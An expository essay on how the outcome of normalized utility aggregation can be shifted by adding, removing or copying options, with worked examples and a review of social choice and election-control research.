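# Changing the Outcome of Normalized Aggregation by Adding, Removing or Copying Options

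## How scores are put on one scale, and where the list of options enters

Normalized aggregation combines the judgements of several people into one ranking. Each person has a utility function, a set of numbers that represent how strongly that person prefers some options to others. An option is anything one can choose or score, such as a policy, a candidate or a bid. Whoever does the aggregation rescales every utility function by a common rule, adds up the rescaled numbers for each option, and ranks the options by their totals. The same method works when the scores come from criteria rather than people, as when a public buyer scores bids on price and on quality.

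Rescaling makes the scores comparable, but it also determines how much each person counts. A rescaling rule uses measurements, such as a person's highest and lowest score, taken over some list of options. Often that list is the menu, the options people are choosing from. The menu setter, who decides what is on the menu, can then change each person's influence without changing anyone's preferences. Unlike strategic voting, in which voters misstate their preferences to gain influence, this effect appears even when every reported utility is sincere.

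### Why raw utilities do not add up

The standard account of utility in economics goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1944). They showed that if a person's preferences over lotteries (chances of getting one option or another) satisfy a few consistency conditions, each option can be given a number so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number.

Suppose a town has to choose between a park, a library and a car park for an empty plot. Alice likes the park best and the car park least. She is indifferent between the library for certain and a lottery that gives the park with probability 0.8 and the car park with probability 0.2, so the numbers 10 for the park, 8 for the library and 0 for the car park represent her preferences. Bob ranks the options in the reverse order. He is indifferent between the library for certain and a lottery that gives the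 car park with probability 0.25 and the park with probability 0.75, so 0 for the park, 1 for the library and 4 for the car park represent his preferences.

These numbers have an arbitrary zero and unit. Adding a constant to all of Alice's utilities, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, doesn't change her preferences over lotteries, so 110, 108 and 100 describe her as well as 10, 8 and 0 do. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord conclude in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that utility functions alone give no meaning to the claim that the gap between coffee and tea for Alice is twice the gap between beer and vodka for Bob. In the town, the raw totals are 10 for the park, 9 for the library and 4 for the car park, so the park wins. Multiplying Bob's numbers by ten doesn't change his preferences, but the totals become 10, 18 and 40, and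 the car park wins.

Requiring society's own preferences to be consistent does not remove the difficulty. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if individuals and society all satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions, and society respects unanimous preferences, then society must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem leaves the weights open, so the units for comparing people's utilities have to come from somewhere else. Börgers and Choo (2017) point out in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* that the theorem even permits a planner to give almost no weight to a person with "bad taste", or extra weight to someone whose preferences are unusual. A weight also has no meaning by itself, because its value depends on which of a person's equally valid utility functions it multiplies, as Karni and Weymark (2024) note in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*.

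### Three rules and the weights they imply

Normalization sets the units by convention. Here uᵢ(x) is person i's utility from option x, and R is the reference set, the set of options used to compute the maximum, minimum, mean or sum. The following three rules matter most in practice.

- Range normalization gives each person's worst option 0 and best option 1: (uᵢ(x) − min uᵢ) / (max uᵢ − min uᵢ).
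- Variance normalization gives each person's utilities the same variance: (uᵢ(x) − mean uᵢ) / (standard deviation of uᵢ).
- Unit-sum normalization makes each person's scores add up to 1. With the worst option at 0, the formula is (uᵢ(x) − min uᵢ) / (sum over R of uᵢ(z) − min uᵢ).

Some applications of unit-sum scaling divide the raw scores by their sum without first shifting them all so that the worst is 0. This makes sense only if zero on the raw scale already means something, as it does for a price or a length.

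Each of the three formulas subtracts the same quantity from a person's utility for every option, so that quantity cancels when two options are compared. In a comparison of x with y, person i contributes wᵢ × (uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)), where wᵢ, the person's effective weight, is 1 divided by the range, the standard deviation or the sum. Each rule is therefore a weighted sum of raw utilities, with weights calculated from those utilities. For the town, with R consisting of the three options, the results are as follows.

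| Rule | Alice's weight | Bob's weight | Bob's weight ÷ Alice's | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | Park |
| Range | 1/10 = 0.100 | 1/4 = 0.250 | 2.5 | Library |
| Variance | 1/4.32 = 0.231 | 1/1.70 = 0.588 | 2.5 | Library |
| Unit-sum | 1/18 = 0.056 | 1/5 = 0.200 | 3.6 | Car park |

Only the ratio of Bob's weight to Alice's affects the result. If the choice moves from the park to the library, Alice loses 2 raw units and Bob gains 1, so the library overtakes the park once the ratio exceeds 2. If it moves from the library to the car park, Alice loses 8 and Bob gains 3, so the car park overtakes the library once the ratio exceeds 8/3, or about 2.7. Range and variance normalization put the ratio between these two thresholds. Unit-sum normalization puts it above both, because Alice rates two of the three options highly and dividing by her large total shrinks all her scores.

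Relative utilitarianism, which adds up range-normalized utilities, is the rule on which economists have done most of their theoretical work. Börgers and Choo interpret its weights without using utility numbers. They ask how much probability a planner would move from person i's best option to i's worst in return for moving a small amount of probability from person j's worst option to j's best. A relative utilitarian always trades these one for one, so the fairness of the trade depends on what "best" and "worst" refer to.

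The menu's effects on the outcome all follow from the fact that wᵢ is computed from R. If R is the menu, the weights depend on which options are listed. Removing the car park, for example, reduces Alice's range from 10 to 2 and raises her weight from 0.1 to 0.5, although her views of the park and the library have not changed. If R is fixed in advance, removing the car park leaves her weight the same. Philosophers call the first choice of R narrow normalization and the second broad normalization.

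### Adding, removing and copying options

A menu setter's basic moves are to add an option, remove one, or add a clone, which is an option that everyone values the same as one already on the menu. Near-clones, which people value almost the same as an existing option, are more common in practice. The rule determines which of these moves shift the weights, and by how much.

The independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is the condition in social choice theory that bears most directly on adding, removing or copying options. The economist Kenneth Arrow introduced it in 1951 as one of several requirements on any method for turning individual preferences into a social ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* describes it as requiring that the social comparison of two options depend only on individual preferences between those two. Arrow proved that with three or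 more options, no method can satisfy IIA while also handling all coherent preferences, always producing a ranking, respecting unanimity and preventing any one person from dictating the result.

Relative utilitarianism violates IIA. Suppose Alice comes to dislike the car park less and raises her score for it from 0 to 5. Her range halves, so her weight doubles to 0.2. The library had been ahead of the park by 1.05 to 1, but the park now wins by 1 to 0.85, even though neither Alice nor Bob has changed their mind about the park or the library.

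In its exact form, IIA compares two profiles of utility functions over a fixed set of options (Baccelli 2022, *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*). The version suited to utilities requires that if everyone's numbers for x and y are the same in both profiles, the social ranking of x and y must be the same too. (Arrow's original condition is stricter, since it requires the same ranking whenever each person puts x and y in the same order in both profiles.) IIA therefore concerns changes in people's opinions about other options, whereas a menu setter changes the list of options. Both kinds of change can affect the ranking of x and y through the weights wᵢ. Fixing the reference set R prevents a menu setter from changing the weights, but the rule still violates IIA because the weights still depend on people's opinions about the other options in R.

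Baccelli also identifies how much of IIA survives. If everyone's utilities for x and y and each person's range are the same in two profiles, relative utilitarianism must rank x and y the same way in both. The other options can therefore affect that ranking only by changing someone's range. Börgers and Choo use a related condition, which they call invariance, under which an option is irrelevant only if everyone regards it as equivalent to a lottery over the remaining options. Such an option can never be anyone's sole best or sole worst, so adding or removing it leaves every range unchanged. Under range normalization, then, a menu setter can change how the other options are ranked only by adding or removing options that somebody likes or dislikes more than everything else on the list.

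### The argument for letting other options count

Dhillon and Mertens, who first gave relative utilitarianism an axiomatic basis, regard dependence on other options as unavoidable if people's preferences are to be compared at all. *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999) opens with a passage from Arrow: if meaningful comparisons between people must rest on their preferences over options, "then the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives must be violated". Arrow adds that to establish that A prefers x to y more strongly than B prefers y to x, one has to see how both people compare x and y "not only to each other but also to other alternatives".

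In the town example, suppose we knew only Alice's and Bob's utilities for the park and the library. Alice prefers the park and Bob the library, but we could not tell whose preference is stronger, because any two distinct utilities can be rescaled to 0 and 1. With the car park included, the gap between park and library is 0.2 of the distance between Alice's best and worst options and 0.25 of Bob's. These fractions can be compared because they don't depend on the units chosen for either person. More generally, Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that cardinal utilities without comparisons between people do not escape Arrow's impossibility if the ranking of two options may depend only on the utilities of those two.

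Dhillon and Mertens weaken Arrow's conditions and prove that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies the weakened versions. Their version of IIA mainly drops the requirement that the social ranking ignore how intense people's preferences are. They took their theorem to refute the common view that social choice needs interpersonal comparisons of utility. Baccelli disagrees, and seems right to, because the other options make such comparisons possible, so giving up IIA amounts to allowing them. Arrow had conceded in 1967 that irrelevant alternatives might be useful for comparing utility between people.

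Baccelli's paper shows a limit of the argument, which assumes that both the zero and the unit of utility are arbitrary. If every utility is positive and its zero is meaningful, one can multiply people's utilities, each raised to a fixed power, instead of adding them. Changing Bob's unit then multiplies every option's product by the same constant, so the ranking stays the same. This removes the need for a third option to set the scale, and the utility version of IIA holds. The method works for scores such as prices or lengths, but using it for von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities requires a further argument that they have a natural zero.

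### Whether zero to one is the right scale

Even if an option's score must depend on the other options, it remains open how it should. Sen raised this question in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), in a passage that Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reproduce. Some people consider it fair to give everyone's worst option 0 and best option 1. Sen called that argument "dubious" because other systems have a comparable symmetry, such as giving the worst option 0 and making each person's utilities sum to 1. In the town example, switching from one of these scales to the other changes the winner from a library to a car park.

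Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reply that one can choose between the scales by testing whether they give everyone an equal say. Suppose one person rates three options 0, 10 and 10, and another rates them 10, 0 and 0. Their preferences are mirror images, so their best-to-worst gaps should presumably count equally. Under Sen's alternative, the first person's gap counts 1/2 and the second's counts 1. Range and variance normalization both pass the test. The reply weakens Sen's example more than his complaint, since at least two scales remain. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer variance to range because the range ignores how the options between the extremes are spread, but they call that conclusion tentative.

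Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, gives a defence of the zero-one scale that does not rely on fairness. He starts from the view that a person's welfare is the extent to which the world satisfies that person's preferences. If Ira and Jill are both at the very bottom of their own rankings, the world satisfies neither's preferences at all, so Jill's bottom cannot be lower than Ira's. The same reasoning applies at the top. So whenever utilities have an upper and a lower bound, setting both bottoms to 0 and both tops to 1 is the only correct comparison. Hausman does not recommend the rule, however. He finds that it conflicts with ordinary judgements about who is better off, and concludes that welfare cannot be the satisfaction of preferences.

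Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord dismiss Hausman's claim that the zero-one scale is unique, since other scales plainly exist. That is too quick, because Hausman could answer that those scales measure something other than how far the world satisfies a preference. Weintraub, in a critical note also titled *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, contends that Hausman's arguments for uniqueness fail on their own terms. Karni and Weymark avoid the issue by treating the choice of the zero-one scale as an ethical decision. They measure the strength of a preference by how much probability of getting their best option a person would give up to satisfy it, and they stipulate that equal probabilities count equally for everyone. They acknowledge that this treats people as having the same capacity for well-being even if they do not, and they do not claim that theirs is the only possible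 measure.

Hausman sets 0 and 1 at the bottom and top of a person's ranking of everything that person has conceived. He says explicitly that they are not the worst and best feasible options in a particular decision. He concedes the odd result that people who are good at imagining bliss come out worse off, because whatever they actually get sits lower on their scale. But whoever sets the menu cannot move that scale. Arrow's passage likewise calls for comparisons with "other alternatives" and does not require that these be up for decision. Neither argument therefore supports computing the range over the menu. The case for doing so is mostly practical, since the people who add up the scores usually have scores only for the options on the menu.

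### Who sets the menu

Menu setters differ a good deal in how much discretion they have and in whether they know they have it. The chair of an election or committee decides which candidates or motions go to a vote, subject to any nomination rules. A public buyer decides which bids to admit, but bidders share that power because each bid is itself an option. The makers of an index, such as the United Nations Human Development Index, choose the best and worst values between which they place each country. Operators of online platforms select the items that users can rate. Developers of AI models choose which answers to show annotators, the people paid or invited to compare or rate them. The developers then use those judgements to train a reward model, which scores new answers in the annotators' place.

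Leaving out options changes the reference set, whether or not anyone intends to change the result. For example, a buyer might throw out a late bid, or a developer might show annotators two answers instead of four to save money.

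## Adding or removing one option in a normalized vote

Adding one option can change the outcome of a normalized vote, even if that option finishes last. Suppose Alice and Bob face a new choice among three options, P, Q and R. A fourth option, D, is not yet included. Alice and Bob's raw utilities are as follows.

| | P | Q | R | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 10 | 0 | 5 | −10 |
| Bob | 4 | 10 | 0 | 5 |

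When the only options are P, Q and R, both people's utilities run from 0 to 10, so range normalization divides each utility by 10. Alice gives P 1.0, Q 0 and R 0.5, while Bob gives P 0.4, Q 1.0 and R 0. P wins with a total of 1.4, against 1.0 for Q and 0.5 for R.

A menu setter who prefers Q now adds D, which Alice finds disastrous and Bob finds middling. D replaces Q as Alice's worst option, so her range doubles from 10 to 20 and the gap between P and Q on her scale halves from 1 to 0.5. Bob's best and worst options are still Q and R, so his scores stay the same. Q gets 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5, against 1.4 for P, 0.75 for R and 0.5 for D. Q wins, although neither Alice nor Bob has changed their mind about P or Q.

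Alice prefers P to Q by 10 raw units and Bob prefers Q to P by 6, so Q overtakes P once Bob's effective weight is more than 10/6 (about 1.67) times Alice's. The two weights were equal before D was added, and D makes Bob's twice Alice's. Any option that Alice rates below about −6.7 would also have put Q ahead, provided that Bob's rating of it fell within his existing range.

The second result is not obviously the wrong one. On the three-option menu, the gap between P and Q takes up Alice's whole scale, and adding D shows that she cares about other things at least as much. Someone who accepts Arrow's point that other options are needed to compare people's preferences could argue that four options give a better measure of Alice's preferences than three. But by the same argument five would be better than four. The utilities give no reason to stop at any particular number, and in practice the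 menu setter decides.

Variance normalization gives the same reversal.

| Rule and menu | Alice's weight | Bob's weight | Total for P | Total for Q | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range, without D | 0.100 | 0.100 | 1.40 | 1.00 | P |
| Range, with D | 0.050 | 0.100 | 1.40 | 1.50 | Q |
| Variance, without D | 0.245 | 0.243 | 1.06 | 0.07 | P |
| Variance, with D | 0.135 | 0.281 | 0.97 | 1.30 | Q |

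Adding D changes both weights. Alice's falls by almost half because her utility for D is far from her other utilities. Bob's rises by about 15 per cent because his utility for D, 5, is close to the average of his other three, 4.67, which makes his utilities less spread out, and a smaller spread means a larger weight. The fall in Alice's weight would have been enough to elect Q even if Bob's weight had not changed.

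### How one option changes a range

Adding an option can widen the range between a person's highest and lowest utilities but never narrow it, so under range normalization it never increases anyone's effective weight. A menu setter who adds an option to shift the relative weights in Bob's favor has to do it by reducing Alice's weight.

Removing an option can only narrow a voter's range or leave it unchanged. Suppose the menu setter removes R from the original three-option menu. R lies in the middle of Alice's scale, so her weight stays at 1/10. R was Bob's only worst option, so his range falls from 10 to 6 and his weight rises to 1/6. P and Q now tie at 1 each.

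The tie occurs because range normalization turns into majority rule when only two options remain. Everyone who prefers one of them gives it 1 and gives the other 0. Variance normalization also turns into majority rule, because it always puts the two options exactly two standard deviations apart. A menu setter who can cut the list to two options can therefore remove all information about how strongly people feel. This helps an option that most people mildly prefer over one that a minority strongly prefers.

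### How one option changes a variance

Suppose a person's utilities over n options have standard deviation s, and a new option lies at distance d from their mean. The new variance is

n/(n+1) × s² + n/(n+1)² × d².

The old spread counts for less because n + 1 options now share the average, and the new option adds an amount that grows with the square of its distance. Setting this expression equal to s² gives the distance at which the two effects cancel:

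d = s × √((n+1)/n).

Adding an option lowers the variance of a person's scores and raises their weight if its score is less than √(1 + 1/n) standard deviations from their mean, where n is the number of options already on the menu. A more distant option does the opposite. With three options on the menu, the square root is about 1.15. Bob's standard deviation is 4.11, so his threshold is about 4.75, and adding D raises his weight because it lies only 0.33 from his mean. Alice's threshold is about 4.71, and adding D lowers her weight because it lies 15 from her mean.

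The formula also shows that a new option can lower a person's weight much more than it can raise it. The weight rises most when the new option lands exactly on the mean, which multiplies the weight by √((n+1)/n). That is a gain of 15.5 per cent on a menu of three and about 5 per cent on a menu of ten. Bob's gain in the example is close to this maximum. A loss has no such limit, because d can be as large as the person's dislike of the new option allows.

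Removing an option from a menu of N options lowers the variance if the option is more than √((N−1)/N) standard deviations from the mean of all N, and raises it if the option is closer.

Variance normalization is therefore sensitive to options that have no effect under range normalization. An option that everyone places between their best and worst existing options leaves every range unchanged but changes nearly every variance. Under variance normalization, almost any new option shifts the weights a little, though only an extreme one shifts them a lot.

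### One option that only one side dreads

As D gets worse for Alice, her scores for P, Q and R all approach 1, so the differences between them shrink towards zero. She still has a preference between P and Q, but it hardly counts in the vote.

The same thing happens in larger groups. Suppose everyone who supports P finds D disastrous, while everyone else rates D between their best and worst old options. As D gets worse for P's supporters, their scores for the old options become nearly equal while the other people's scores stay fixed, so the ranking of the old options approaches the one the others would have chosen by themselves. D gets 0 from every supporter of P, so it doesn't win unless the others like it far better than the old options. The conclusion is the same with variance normalization, because a bad enough D leaves P's supporters with almost no influence over the ranking of the old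 options.

Suppose 99 people have Alice's utilities and one person has Bob's. With P, Q and R on the menu, P beats Q by 98.4 points. Adding D, which the 99 rate at −1,640, widens each of their ranges to 1,650, so each now prefers P to Q by only 10/1,650, or about 0.006 points. Their combined preference is 0.6 points, which exactly cancels Bob's preference for Q. If they rate D any lower, Bob's preference outweighs theirs and Q beats P.

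A utility of −1,640 can represent an ordinary preference. It means that each of the 99 would not accept a risk of D greater than 1 in 165 in order to have P instead of Q. Most people would refuse a risk of that size if D were death or financial ruin and P and Q were a park and a library.

In most real decisions the menu setter cannot use this method. It requires an option that one side dreads and the other does not, and disasters are usually bad for everybody. If Bob also rated D at −10, both ranges would be 20 and P would still win, by 1.7 to 1.5. Nomination rules, a legal test or a feasibility check would also normally exclude an option that nobody proposes to carry out, and the other participants might ask why it was there.

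The ballot's scale sets another limit. If a ballot allows only whole numbers from 0 to k, and a voter gives P and Q different scores, the gap between them is at least 1/k of the voter's range, whatever else is on the ballot. On a scale from 0 to 2, adding options can at most halve a voter's weight.

Removing such an option is easier to justify than adding one. If D is already on the menu, a menu setter who wants P can propose removing it and truthfully say that it has no chance of winning. The removal doubles Alice's weight.

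### Control of elections by the chair

Computer scientists who work on voting have studied menu setters for decades. They call the person who runs the election the chair, and they call it control when the chair changes the structure of the election to get a preferred outcome. This research began with *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?* (Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, 1987; journal version 1992), which considers a chair who knows how everyone will vote and can add, delete or partition candidates or voters. It shows that some voting rules can be controlled in principle but are hard to control in practice, because working out how takes too much computation.

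Their terms are still in use. A voting rule is immune to a type of control if the chair can never succeed by that method. It is vulnerable if the chair can sometimes succeed and a fast algorithm can determine when. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the election. The rule is resistant if the chair can sometimes succeed but determining when is NP-hard. No one knows a fast algorithm that solves every instance of an NP-hard problem, and finding one would also give fast algorithms for a very large class of other problems that have no known ones.

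Menton (2018), in *Normalized Range Voting Broadly Resists Control*, applied these ideas to normalized range voting, which is essentially relative utilitarianism. In plain range voting, each voter gives each candidate a whole number from 0 to k, and the highest total wins. Normalized range voting first rescales each ballot so that the voter's lowest score becomes 0 and the highest becomes k. If a voter gives every candidate the same score, the ballot does not count. Menton reports the following election with k = 2.

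| Candidate | Score from each of the first seven voters | Score from each of the next four | Score from each of the last four |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Every ballot already runs from 0 to 2, so normalization changes nothing. Candidate a wins with 14 points, b has 12 and c has 8. If the chair deletes c, b becomes the favourite of the last four voters, and normalization raises their score for b from 1 to 2. Candidate b then beats a by 16 to 14. This matches the majority vote between the two, with eight voters for b and seven for a.

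Under plain range voting, the last four voters would still give b one point each, and a would win by 14 to 12. The result would be the same if officials set each voter's scale by their highest and lowest scores among all the original nominees, including any the chair later struck off. But whoever controls the nominations would still influence the scale.

Menton then classified both rules for every standard type of control. The results for adding and deleting candidates are these.

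| What the chair tries to do | Plain range voting | Normalized range voting |
|---|---|---|
| Make a candidate win by adding others | Immune | Resistant |
| Stop a candidate from winning by adding others | Vulnerable | Resistant |
| Make a candidate win by deleting others | Vulnerable | Resistant |
| Stop a candidate from winning by deleting others | Immune | Resistant |

The entries for plain range voting hold because a candidate's total doesn't depend on who else is standing. Adding candidates can't lift a loser above the existing winner, but a stronger newcomer can beat that winner. Deleting candidates can remove those with higher totals than the chair's favourite, but it can't hurt a candidate who is already ahead.

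Normalized range voting is resistant to 20 of the 22 standard types of control. This matches the best result then known for any natural voting rule, which *Control Complexity in Bucklin and Fallback Voting* (Erdélyi, Fellows and colleagues, 2012) had established for fallback voting, a mixture of ranking and approval. Menton concedes that the rule's sensitivity to the list of candidates looks like a defect, but argues that this sensitivity produces so many resistances. That is true, but counting resistances makes the rule look better than it is. For two of the four entries above, normalization turns something the chair can't do at all into something the chair can do with enough computation.

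Plain range voting is immune only if voters keep the same scores when the list changes. Menton notes that voters who want the most influence would give their favourite the top score and their least liked candidate the bottom one. If voters do this on a plain range ballot, they are normalizing their own scores, and the chair can again change the outcome by changing the list, despite the immunity shown in the table.

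### Why finding the right menu can be hard

Menton proved resistance by constructing elections in which the chair's task is equivalent to a known hard problem. The hitting set problem is to find at most k members from a collection of groups such that every group contains at least one of them.

In the corresponding election, candidate c is ahead of candidate w, and the chair wants to make w win by adding spoiler candidates from a given list. Each group in the puzzle becomes a bloc of voters who like certain spoilers best, c next and w least. Each voter in the bloc gives c 2 points if none of those spoilers is standing, but normalization reduces this to 1 if any of them is. Each added spoiler also lowers w's score by 4 points, because four other voters like that spoiler best and w second. So w wins only if the chair finds at most k spoilers that include a favorite of every bloc.

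The mechanism is the same as with Alice and D, except that the new candidates widen the voters' ranges from the top. The problem is difficult because there are many blocs and many possible spoilers, each with a cost. A chair who knows of one option that all opponents strongly dislike and no allies do avoids this difficulty.

Menton's proofs for adding and deleting candidates cover the scale from 0 to 2 and, by multiplying the scores, any scale from 0 to an even k. *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (Chavrimootoo, Clingerman and colleagues, 2026) extends them by proving that the same ballots elect the same winners when the permitted scale is longer, so a hard election on the 0-to-2 scale is just as hard on a scale from 0 to 3 or from 0 to 5. With k = 1, normalization has no effect and the rule is ordinary approval voting.

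### Whether hardness protects a short menu

Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2008) give the most confident defence of computational hardness as a protection against control, in *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control*. They argue that if a committee's chair could rig the agenda but would need a million years to work out how, then for practical purposes the chair can't do it. They were thinking particularly of automated settings, where software agents may hold hundreds of elections a minute and nobody can check every organizer. They also point out that it makes no sense to ask how often a problem is hard before showing that it is hard at all.

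NP-hardness, however, concerns how the work grows as elections get larger, and it sets no minimum amount of work for an election of a given size. A chair who can include or leave out each of ten candidates has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible menus, and a laptop can count the votes for all of them almost instantly. Twenty optional candidates give about a million menus, which is still manageable. Trying every menu becomes hopeless with something like a hundred optional candidates, which give about 10³⁰ menus, but committees, public buyers and juries rarely vote on that many options.

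This holds well beyond normalized range voting. Chen, Faliszewski and colleagues (2014) observe in *Elections with Few Voters* that control problems almost always become tractable when there are few candidates, meaning that the part of the running time that grows explosively depends only on the number of candidates. The search just described is such an algorithm for normalized range voting.

A long list of options protects a vote less than it seems to, because a chair may need only a small change. In Menton's example, one deletion is enough. Someone who trims a list of 300 applicants and wants to keep one favourite can test every single deletion with 299 counts, and every pair of deletions with another 44,551. Chen and colleagues use a hiring committee as one of their main examples, since somebody usually removes most applications before the members vote, and "a particularly crafty agent"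 could remove those who stand in a favourite's way. They study rules that include plurality and the Borda count but not normalized range voting. For those rules, preventing a particular candidate from winning by adding or deleting others one at a time is tractable when there are few voters.

Bui, Chavrimootoo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Approximating Electoral Control Problems* that NP-hardness may not protect an election, because a chair may be content with an approximate solution that deletes a few more candidates than necessary. Under plurality voting, they find an approximation method for making a candidate win by deleting candidates, but its guarantee is weak, and no such method exists for control by adding candidates. They do not cover normalized range voting.

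A voting rule that is "resistant" to control may still be easy to control in typical elections. Menton warns that worst-case analysis does not guarantee that control is hard on average, and Erdélyi and colleagues call it "at best an indication of security against control attempts, rather than a proof". To find out how hard typical elections are to control, one has to run algorithms on them. *Control Complexity in Bucklin, Fallback, and Plurality Voting* (Rothe and Schend, 2012) does this for the three rules in its title.

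The newest study of normalized range voting, by Chavrimootoo and colleagues, examines whether different types of control succeed in exactly the same elections. For normalized range voting, they find only the coincidences that hold under every voting rule. One of their examples shows that deleting a last-placed candidate can change the winner even when losing any one voter cannot. It has 14 voters and three candidates, with 17 points for a, 14 for b and 11 for c. No single voter could change the winner by staying at home, since one ballot can reduce a's 3-point lead by at most 2, but deleting c makes b the winner. (The paper reports a's score after the deletion as 8, but its ballots add up to 12. Since b has 14 points, b wins either way.)

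The chair may not know the votes, which is a better obstacle than the difficulty of the computation. Rothe and Schend, like others in the field, assume the chair knows all the voters' preferences, but few real chairs do before a secret ballot. This protection is weaker in small groups, where, as Chen and colleagues note, members may know each other well enough to predict the votes. It disappears if the chair can still change the list of options after seeing the scores.

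## Copying an option: range, variance and unit-sum scaling compared

Under some voting rules, a menu setter can change the winner by listing the same option twice. Tideman (1987), in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, gives an example from his childhood. At 12, he ran for class treasurer against Michelle. After a quick calculation, he nominated her best friend, Charlotte, and won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. If all of Charlotte's voters had Michelle as their second choice, Michelle would have beaten him 23 to 13 without Charlotte on the ballot.

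Tideman calls two or more candidates (but not the whole field) a set of clones if no voter ranks an outsider between two of them or level with any of them. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing one clone never changes whether some member of the set wins or whether any particular outsider wins. Plurality voting, in which each voter names one candidate, fails because clones split their supporters' votes.

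The Borda count fails in the opposite direction. It gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it on each ballot. Suppose three voters prefer A to B and two prefer B to A, so A wins by 3 to 2. If someone then nominates B′, whom every voter ranks just below B, the scores become 7 for B, 6 for A and 2 for B′, and B wins. This result depends on how the voters order the two clones, which the menu setter doesn't control. If the three voters who prefer A put B′ above B, A wins with 6 points to 5 for B′ and 4 for B.

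Some rules pass Tideman's test. The alternative vote repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and transfers those ballots to their next choices, so an eliminated clone's votes go to the other clones. Tideman's own rule, ranked pairs, accepts the majority results between pairs of candidates in order of margin, largest first, and skips any that contradict those already accepted. *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule* (Zavist and Tideman, 1989) settled the remaining tied cases with a special tie-breaking procedure. But these rules use only rankings, so they avoid the problem partly by ignoring how strongly anyone prefers one option to another, which is the information normalized aggregation is meant to keep.

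### One exact copy

The simplest test of normalized sums uses an exact clone, which everyone values the same as the original. Ann and Bob have these utilities for three options.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Bob | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |

Range normalization leaves the utilities unchanged because both people's utilities already run from 0 to 1. X wins with 1.05, against 1.00 for Y and 0.10 for Z. An exact copy of X also gets 1.05, and nothing else changes. An exact copy cannot change anyone's highest or lowest utility, so range normalization is immune to exact clones.

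X also wins at first under variance normalization. Ann's standard deviation is 0.450 and Bob's is 0.460, so X gets about 2.33 and Y about 2.17. (These totals don't subtract each person's mean, which wouldn't change the ranking.) Adding a second X raises Ann's standard deviation to 0.476 and lowers Bob's to 0.419. Y then wins by about 2.39 to 2.22, even though nobody's preferences have changed and the second X is identical to the first.

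X is far from Ann's average and fairly close to Bob's, so copying X lowers Ann's weight and raises Bob's. A menu setter who prefers Y therefore does best to copy X, much as Tideman nominated his rival's friend. Copying Y does the opposite and widens X's lead from 0.16 to 0.43.

Other scales that measure a person's spread by an average have the same weakness. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* gives two of them, the mean absolute difference between pairs of options and the mean absolute deviation from the median. The table shows Bob's weight divided by Ann's under each rule. Ann prefers X to Y by 1 and Bob prefers Y to X by 0.95, so Y wins when the ratio is above 1/0.95, or about 1.053.

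| Rule | X listed once | X listed twice | X listed twenty times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Variance | 0.977 | 1.137 | 1.377 |
| Mean absolute difference | 1.000 | 1.300 | 1.814 |
| Mean absolute deviation from the median | 1.000 | 1.900 | 1.900 |
| Unit-sum | 1.048 | 1.909 | 10.050 |

X wins under every rule when it appears once. When it appears twice or more, it wins only under range normalization.

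### How far copying can go

Under variance normalization there is a limit to what copies of a single option can do. Suppose the menu starts with n options, a person's utilities have standard deviation s, and the copied option lies z standard deviations from that person's mean. If the added copies make up a share q of the new menu, the new variance is

(1 − q) × s² × (1 + q × z²).

The factor 1 − q is the same for everyone, so it cancels when we compare two people's weights. The last factor remains, and it lowers the relative weight of people who find the copied option unusually good or bad. Since z cannot exceed √(n−1), copying one option can change the ratio between two people's weights by a factor of at most √n, which is about 1.7 on a menu of three and 3.2 on a menu of ten. In the example, Bob's weight approaches 1.41 times Ann's as the number of copies of X grows.

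Unit-sum normalization has no such limit. Each copy of X adds a person's utility for X, measured from their worst option, to the sum that divides all their scores. A person therefore loses weight with every copy unless X is their worst option. Bob loses very little weight because he gives X only 0.05.

The effect is a numerical form of vote-splitting. Suppose the 23 classmates who voted for Michelle or Charlotte valued the two girls equally and well above Tideman, while his own 13 voters valued him well above both girls, whom they also valued equally. Under unit-sum normalization, each of the 23 gives half a point to each girl, so Tideman wins with 13 points to each girl's 11.5, though he would have lost to Michelle alone by 23 to 13. Range normalization gives each girl 23 points and Tideman 13. Unit-sum scaling is also common in the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a method for scoring options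 on several criteria, where copies have caused a long dispute.

### Redundant options

An exact copy of an option is the simplest case of what Dhillon and Mertens call a redundant alternative, an option that everyone considers equivalent to the same lottery over the other options. For a copy of X, one such lottery gives X with certainty.

Dhillon and Mertens replace Arrow's IIA with the independence of redundant alternatives. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) contains a similar condition for choices under uncertainty. Applied to lotteries, this version concerns two profiles of preferences over the same options and a subset S such that, in both profiles, every option outside S is redundant given S. If everyone's preferences over S are the same in both profiles, society's preferences over S must be the same too.

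Relative utilitarianism satisfies this condition because a redundant option can't extend anyone's utility range over S, so the weights are the same in both profiles.

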